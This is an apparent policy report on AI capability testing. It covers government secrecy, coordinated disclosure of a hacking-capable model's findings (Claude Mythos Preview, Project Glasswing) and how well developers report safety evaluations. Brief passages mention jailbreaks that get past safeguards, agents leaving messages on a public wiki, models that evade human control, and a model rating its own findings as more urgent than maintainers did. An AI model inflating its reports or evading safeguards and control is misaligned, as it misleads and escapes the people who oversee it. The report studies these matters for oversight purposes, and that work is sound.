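Keeping dangerous details within government should reduce the number of people who can leak them. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A single break-in might then expose findings from several companies, and stealing those from each company separately would have been harder.

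The main problem with secrecy is that it makes mistakes harder to find. When OpenAI's staff discovered that a label in their test software had been revealing how many right answers to expect on a protein test, they could retire the test and tell readers why. A similar fault in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years. A dangerous model would escape review if the fault made it look weak, and defenders might have to wait for a useful tool if the fault made a harmless model look dangerous.

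In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order makes such mistakes more likely to go uncorrected, because the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. No outside expert checks either step. The NSA may be the most technically capable agency for this work, but it also has an interest in weaknesses that nobody has repaired, which is another reason for an outside check.

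Secrecy also gives the public little reason to trust the process. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests have undermined confidence in the administration's ability to oversee AI. A reader who disagrees has no published record of tests to cite. The Associated Press contrasts confidential AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison works fairly well for a bare rating but not for transcripts, which could help someone misuse a model, whereas a crash-test report doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

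The government could publish a short record after each model's release, giving the model's name and version, the date of the test, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model was covered. Even the Frontier Model Forum's cautious rules for biology results allow a dangerous model to be named once it is publicly released. If the same rule applied to cyber results, the Kimi K3 report could have named the American models it included that were already on sale.

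Liu first proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

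This would help with technical errors and with pressure from companies. It would help less with political pressure, because the centres depend on government funding and their findings could remain classified. A centre that disagreed with the NSA might have no way to tell the public. Letting the centres state publicly whether they agreed with each designation, without giving their reasons, would strengthen the check and reveal very little.

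The second proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water company or a regional bank could see whether it qualified. The order contains no such criteria, and Liu argues that without them nobody can properly assess whether a partner is eligible. I find this proposal easier to accept than the first, because the criteria would give an attacker almost no help and a company left off the list would have grounds to ask why.

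## When should those who must defend against a capability be told first?

Most people who can fix a flaw in widely used software work outside government, for technology companies or as volunteers. Security researchers usually tell them about a flaw before telling the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In 2024 policy researchers proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. Two years later Anthropic improvised its own for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into every major operating system and web browser.

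### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software a hospital uses to store patient records. The researcher, known as the finder, reports it privately to the software's vendor. If the software is open-source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code, the report goes to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. An embargo then begins, during which both sides keep the flaw secret while the vendor writes a repair, called a patch. The vendor releases the patch, the hospital installs it, and the finder publishes the details so others can learn from them.

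The embargo has a deadline because some vendors would otherwise never fix the flaw. The usual limit is 90 days from discovery, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). If the vendor releases a patch sooner, the finder typically publishes about 45 days after the release, which gives users time to install the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten the first of these periods for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Shorter embargoes make sense if other people's AI models will soon find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time, but they don't make the flaws quicker to repair.

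### Where a capability differs from a flaw

The comparison with software works well for the individual flaws a model finds, since each has a maintainer who can fix it. It works less well for the model's ability to find flaws, because a developer can restrict its own model, but no patch stops a rival from training one with the same skill.

Biological capabilities fit the comparison even less well. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders more carefully and health agencies could prepare treatments. Each measure would give only partial protection, and some would take years, so nobody could say when the repair was finished and it was safe to publish.

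The time available to defenders depends largely on other developers. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, argue that early warning can work as long as attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Attackers learn of the capability once it is publicized, and they may get a model that has it through theft, a release of the model for anyone to download, or a rival developer's progress.

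When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave up the first condition and relied on the second, but it could not rely on that for long. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it planned to offer to a small set of companies. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards.

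### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a reporting system for "dual-use" capabilities, which pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. The system has three roles, whose names come from software security.

Finders, who discover the capability, include the developer's own staff, evaluators it hires, independent researchers and government testers. The proposal would have Congress require developers to report what they find by a set deadline, and would protect whistleblowers who report it instead.

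A coordinator, preferably a federal office, receives the reports, checks what kind of danger each describes and passes on the important ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With a single office, a researcher would not have to guess whether to send a worrying biology result to the health department, the energy department or the police.

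Defenders can act on the danger. For each type of risk, a lead agency would run a standing group of other agencies, companies and outside experts, so that a report on a cyber risk, for example, would reach all of them at once. The government could also warn allied countries. The coordinator would keep responsibility for dangers that no agency covers, such as a model that evades human control, until it found someone suitable to take them on.

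The proposal sets the urgency of each report by adapting a method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. Officials rate each flaw on factors such as how easily attackers could exploit it and how much it would harm the public. The ratings determine which of four instructions applies, from "Track" for flaws that can wait to "Act" for the most urgent. The ratings would need agreed definitions, because one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Reports of threats to hundreds of lives or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

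O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an imagined case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result, the company tightens security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

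The United States has adopted some of this, mostly in voluntary form.

| Part of the proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers must report capabilities to the federal government | No such duty. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required some reporting, and state laws cover only part of the gap |
| A federal coordinator receives and passes on reports | The Treasury-led clearinghouse does this for software flaws, not for capabilities |
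| Government staff can test models themselves | They do, under voluntary agreements |
| Everyone uses one scale of urgency | Developers set their own thresholds, and the federal cyber threshold is classified |
| Developers help defenders use the capability | Anthropic and OpenAI do this for cyber |

### Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview real software in a sealed environment and asked it to find a security flaw. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

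The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. In a test on a set of Firefox flaws, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Many more people could carry out an attack with a model like this, so defenders had reason to want an early warning.

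Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws. Six were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sold networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials, but did not say when they began.

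Everyone else received the main conclusion, the test scores and technical accounts of a few repaired flaws. Anthropic withheld the rest because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. In place of some details it published hashes, short codes computed from its private reports. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the report existed when the hash was published, but not that the flaw it describes is serious. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal these reports within 135 days of telling the maintainers.

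### What defenders did with the time

Companies that could repair their own products acted quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic reported that, by 22 May, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software.

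Open-source projects had a much harder time. By the same date, Anthropic had told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he objected that the company was withholding the details and asking readers to trust it. Anthropic had already responded to part of this, pointing out that most of the 90-day embargoes were still running and that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

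Those explanations have since weakened. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to figures preserved in an Openwall mailing list message (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or 12%. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports had no known patch more than five months later. Some were probably mistaken, since Anthropic sends many reports without an independent check, and maintainers may have judged others not worth fixing. But these reasons are unlikely to account for all of them.

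Outside checks also suggest that the model overstates how urgent its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), whose employer sells data on software flaws, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed with Claude far more often, giving the same rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed only 202. Inflated ratings make it harder for a volunteer with time to fix three flaws this week to pick the most urgent from 20 reports marked "critical".

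The imagined case from 2024 assumed that defenders who were warned in time would finish the repairs. In practice, there were too few people to check reports and write patches, which limited what defenders could do with the warning. Anthropic acknowledged this in June and said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that a new initiative called Akrites had launched to handle disclosures on this scale. If repairs don't speed up, Anthropic will have to choose between publishing many unpatched flaws and granting constant exceptions once the 30-day limit begins in January.

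### Complaints from smaller firms

The first partners were mostly large American companies, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that had no access. Partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that US lawmakers and others argued this could disadvantage smaller organisations.

Anthropic replied that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. It then changed the rule to let them share findings with outsiders, including regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together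 financial authorities from many countries.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join the programme, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by the number of people affected is a sensible way to decide who repairs shared software. A small hospital can't fix its own operating system, but it benefits when Microsoft does, even if nobody at the hospital has heard of the programme.

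But the hospital still has to install the patch, and may have less time to do so than before. Attackers can see from a patch which part of the code was faulty, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. Small organisations therefore needed an early warning to prepare for a larger number of urgent updates, even if they had no use for the model. The public announcement gave them a general warning but did not identify which of their systems would need attention first.

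### Complaints from other countries

European institutions had no access at first. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to its own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

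The limited release also left it unclear whether Anthropic had binding duties for Mythos Preview under the EU AI Act. The Decoder explained that it would if the model counted as being on the European market. Under EU guidelines, even internal use can count if it is essential to a product or service offered there. The Commission said it was examining the matter. If a limited release does not count, a company could owe European regulators less information about a dangerous model it restricts to a few partners than about a weaker model on general sale.

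In early June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join the programme. Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on how the agency would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few undisclosed organisations in India also received access that month.

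Then, in mid-June, the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 for customers worldwide (Tabios, 2026, *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview version, but ENISA lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against the government over the limits on foreign access.

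The commerce secretary first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, as Constantin (2026) reported on 27 June in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The administration lifted the controls three days later but warned that it could reimpose them. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's offer, but without access to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

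Some of this caution may be justified. The model can be used to attack as well as defend, so each new user adds a risk of theft or misuse, and Anthropic needed to know that ENISA could keep it secure. But European hospitals also depend on software written in Europe that no American partner would think to check. Letting a government coordinator choose the recipients, as the 2024 proposal would, might not be fairer to other countries, since in June the government treated foreign defenders worse than Anthropic had planned to.

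The fairest arrangement would treat the parts of the result separately. Maintainers in any country should hear about flaws in their own software, because the report lets them fix it without access to the model. Foreign governments should get the general warning no later than the public does. Access to the model most needs restricting, and Anthropic has since made its criteria for access more open. Security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes similar vetting for the latest version.

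### Telling rival developers

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability has good reason to warn its rivals, whose next models may have it too. But O'Brien and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share evaluation results, partly because they feared leaking trade secrets and partly because they were unsure whether antitrust law allowed it.

Antitrust law stops competitors from cooperating in ways that harm customers. If one company tells another that its model can now write working attacks on browsers, the warning helps with safety but also reveals what a future product can do. If the two then agree to delay their releases, customers wait longer and neither company falls behind the other, which could look like a cartel. A company could reduce the legal risk by limiting the warning to the capability and how to test for it, leaving out launch dates and prices, and letting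 each recipient decide separately what to do.

The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement of this kind in March 2025, under which its member companies undertook to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. The agreement gives them an established channel, but developers outside the Forum aren't part of it, and the public can't see how much the members exchange. Anthropic's launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models but also maintain browsers and operating systems that needed repair. Their inclusion is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would warn a rival that had nothing to fix.

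Reporting to a government coordinator would reduce the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to deal with each other directly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend modelling the legal protections on a 2015 US law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. As passed, that law also included an antitrust exemption. A similar exemption for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities would help, provided it did not cover agreements about when to release products.

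### Reports from outside researchers

Sometimes an outsider discovers the problem and needs to tell the developer. For example, outside researchers found the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. A researcher might also find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed.

Developers have long had channels for reporting ordinary security flaws, but these don't always suit problems with a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models from the security programme and gives a separate email address for safety problems and "jailbreaks" (ways round a model's safeguards). Under a version of the policy on the reporting platform HackerOne, Anthropic will generally presume good faith but keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher has shown it. A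 cautious researcher might decide that testing the model isn't worth the legal risk.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects.

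The last remedy matters because many jailbreaks work on models from several companies. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and if that company publishes its fix, attackers can try the same jailbreak on the other companies' models. Researchers currently have to find the right contact at each company and persuade them all to keep to the same embargo. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers should say how quickly they will respond. A researcher who hears nothing for weeks may decide that only publishing will get the problem fixed, and attackers would then learn of it at the same time as the companies that still had to fix it.

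## How informative are the results that developers publish?

Most people can't test a model without its safeguards or see a developer's confidential reports, so they depend on what the developer publishes, usually in a system card. Researchers who have checked these documents closely find that the best of them contain plenty of useful detail but often omit facts a reader needs to interpret a score.

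### What a reader needs to know about a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and marked it, how the testers drew out the model's ability, the score, the baseline for comparison and the developer's interpretation.

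A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum, and a full point for adding most of a longer list of details. To earn half a point on one criterion, the report must state whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the scores that would count as evidence, justify them and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.

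McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of it, because picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A developer that chose the threshold after seeing the score could choose one that made the model look safe.

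Other criteria concern how the developer reached its conclusion. For example, the report should state how long safety staff had to consider the results before release, since some developers have allowed only hours or days. It should also mention any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

Under STREAM, developers don't lose marks for withholding hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a badly designed test, although readers would then have enough information to spot the bad design.

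### Three cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting as a whole look better than it is. For most tests, two of them marked the card separately, and then all three settled any differences. They invited each company's safety team to object before they finalised the marks.

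The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one OpenAI test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for another on biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human markers.

The companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one card met the criterion partly or fully. No card met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation fully and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

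The o3 card has one good and one bad example of how to report a change to a test. OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions. It also reported results for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI mentioned that the model had to choose a single answer, but not how this change could affect the result. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would think that the new model was no better at virology.

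SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers in the card that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the scores had risen but not whether they were worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This changes the impression the card gives, although the comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

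Anthropic's card reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't include a sample question. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or multi-step plans, and a high score would be much more alarming if they asked for plans.

The cards were also hard to compare. All three gave results for some version of the virology test, but Google included confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a score is, and left out the human baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic included the baseline but left out the intervals. Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards, a standard format for evaluation results, to deal with this sort of inconsistency.

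Three cards about one type of risk can't show how well the whole industry reports, and Reed and colleagues accept that other people might mark some items differently. The marks are also lower because STREAM counts information only if it appears in the card itself. A developer gets no credit, for example, for a human baseline that readers could find in the test designer's paper. The rule is strict but reasonable, because few readers will look up a separate paper for every score.

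### Why developers leave details out

Worries about hazards and contaminated tests may explain some of these omissions, but Reed and colleagues think developers could still publish a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did for one test in 2024. They suggest that companies give sensitive details of the elicitation to an independent third party, which could then confirm publicly that the testers had followed good practice.

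Developers are also reluctant to state in advance which results would change their minds. Many prefer to weigh all the evidence together because the science of evaluation is still developing. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic's card gave a threshold for each test but not how several results would combine to change the conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be premature. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the company could later revise with an explanation. This seems a fair compromise, because readers could see when the company had changed its mind and judge its reasons.

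Companies also often have to prepare cards on tight commercial schedules. But many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and the test designer's paper often gives the question count or human baseline. Lack of time is a better excuse for not running an extra experiment than for omitting facts the company already has.

### When one score misleads

A well-described score can still mislead if it comes from only one version of the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows this with four models that were then at or near the frontier.

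Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's underlying ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refused to answer. To test the safeguards, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. An automated marker then judged whether each model had helped.

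| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A regulator needs both the chemistry scores and the refusal rates to judge how dangerous these models are. GPT-4o and o1 have similar chemistry scores, but an ordinary user could get help from GPT-4o far more often. o1 refuses about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro but scores much higher on chemistry, so it would give much more help to anyone who stole it or found a way round its safeguards.

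The two scores together suggest different precautions for each model. If 60% on the chemistry test were the highest acceptable score, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI could offer o1 online but would have to protect it well against theft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe enough for anyone to download. If the limit were 80%, all four models would be acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning to fix the safeguards before building a more capable model.

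Bowen and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a safety rating. There were only 39 requests, so a rate of 10–15% means a model helped with about four to six. The chemistry questions measure knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and if it refuses reliably, its hidden abilities matter less. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other score is still useful for planning. Refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the safeguards are ready for a more dangerous successor, and ability scores for a well-guarded model show how bad it would be if the model were stolen. The argument for measuring hidden abilities is stronger, because people have repeatedly found ways around safeguards.

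Another objection is that a company may have to create a version of its model without safeguards just for the test, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk.

Pre-mitigation scores aren't always higher than post-mitigation scores. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored better than the version without. The extra training that stops a model from refusing may also have made the version without safeguards slightly less capable. A company that reports only a pre-mitigation score could therefore underestimate what its model can do.

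In early 2025, few companies published results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for doing so with o1. Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and said that refusals had increased but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't define the term or report results with the safeguards on. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, reporting no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", and didn't make clear which version it had tested.

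### What newer reports add

More recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fix some of these problems. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives two scores for its test of hands-on biological knowledge, one with refusals counted as wrong and one with them counted as right. A reader can work out from the 27-percentage-point gap that Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions, which is the kind of information STREAM calls for. OpenAI also disclosed the faulty label in its protein test, although it could have dropped the test without comment.

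For anyone assessing OpenAI's judgement, the biggest gap in the Astra card is the missing detail about the biological and chemical attack scenarios. Without it, most readers can't check whether the published questions cover the attacks that worry OpenAI most. OpenAI has also revised the card, so anyone quoting it needs to note the date.

Anthropic's cyber results from June 2026 are close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, because they cover the same model without its cyber safeguards (Mythos 5) and with them (Fable 5). But the Fable 5 score measures what happens when the filters work, not how often a determined attacker would get past them. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies test how easily people can get round the safeguards and report those results separately.

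Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes its cyber tests much more fully than the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card described its biology tests. But the two descriptions cover different risks, so they don't prove that Google's reporting has improved overall.

Chinese developers have a weaker record. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the report on DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2 included a brief one showing how rarely the model complied with requests related to crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. More recently, government testers in the United States and Britain have published cyber results for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, so readers don't depend entirely on the developers.

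Good reporting matters even more for models that anyone can download, including many Chinese models and Meta's Llama 3.1, because a developer can't withdraw them once people have copies. Meta's single sentence about Llama 3.1 was therefore inadequate.

Developers sometimes release a model without a card. xAI launched Grok 4 without one in July 2025, although it had committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of the framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August. A developer covered by California's law must now publish at least a summary of its results when it releases a model.

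Missing cards also distort research on reporting. Reed and colleagues could compare only companies that had published enough to assess, so a company that publishes a mediocre card may attract more criticism than one that publishes nothing.

### What companies promise to share

Readers should be able to learn from a developer's safety framework what to expect before a model card appears. The organisation SaferAI rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave less credit for wording such as "may consider" than for a firm promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

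To score highly on the criterion covering evaluation results, a company must commit to telling the authorities promptly when a model crosses a risk threshold and to publishing its assessments of risks and safeguards. A broader criterion covers what information the company will share with governments and other companies.

| Company | Overall score | Sharing evaluation results | Sharing information with governments and industry |
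|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% | 25% |

Anthropic scored best on sharing evaluation results because it promised summaries to the public and its staff, and reports to its board and a separate oversight trust. It also promised to notify an authority if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its decisions on major releases, but did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached its Critical threshold. All 12 companies scored zero on a related criterion, a commitment to let external evaluators write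 up their findings without interference.

These scores measure what companies promise, and companies have done both more and less than they promised. OpenAI announced before Astra's release that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, although the framework SaferAI assessed didn't commit it to giving such a warning. Google published a detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro, although its framework didn't commit it to publishing evaluation results. xAI did less than it had promised with Grok 4. SaferAI acknowledges that its method can underrate companies that do more than they commit to in writing and overrate those that do less.

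SaferAI's overall scores are a particularly poor guide to how openly developers share evaluation results, because that criterion counts for only about 1% of the total (25% × 50% × 10% × 85%). Magic could go from 0% to 100% on it and gain only one point overall.

The weights also affect the ranking. Anthropic came first largely because of its high score for governance, one of four equally weighted areas. If governance had counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three areas had shared the difference equally, OpenAI would have come first by 33% to 32%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous to G42.

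The totals are low partly because the standard is ambitious. It draws on practices that nuclear power and aviation developed over decades. As a more modest target, SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The ratings are also becoming outdated. SaferAI assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

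### Ratings of whole companies

Two broader indexes track how companies change over time. The older one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, began in 2023 by scoring 10 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores in that first edition were between 47 and 54 out of 100.

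The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall came from changes to the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The 17-point drop is therefore weak evidence that any particular company became more secretive.

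The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, ten points above the best score in 2024, so a high score is achievable even on the stricter indicators. Stanford University (2025) attributes the wide spread in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

But a high score doesn't mean that a company reports its dangerous capability evaluations well, because the index covers many other topics. A company could gain points by describing its training data while publishing little about biological weapons. Companies also took part in different ways. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team prepared reports for the other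 six, including Anthropic. A company that prepares its own report can point out disclosures the team might have missed.

The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), concentrates on safety. Expert reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. In information sharing, three companies received grades between B- and B+, and the other six received D+ or lower. Grades were worse for risk assessment, where no company did better than C+ and four failed. A company can therefore get a respectable grade for sharing information despite a poor one for assessing risk.

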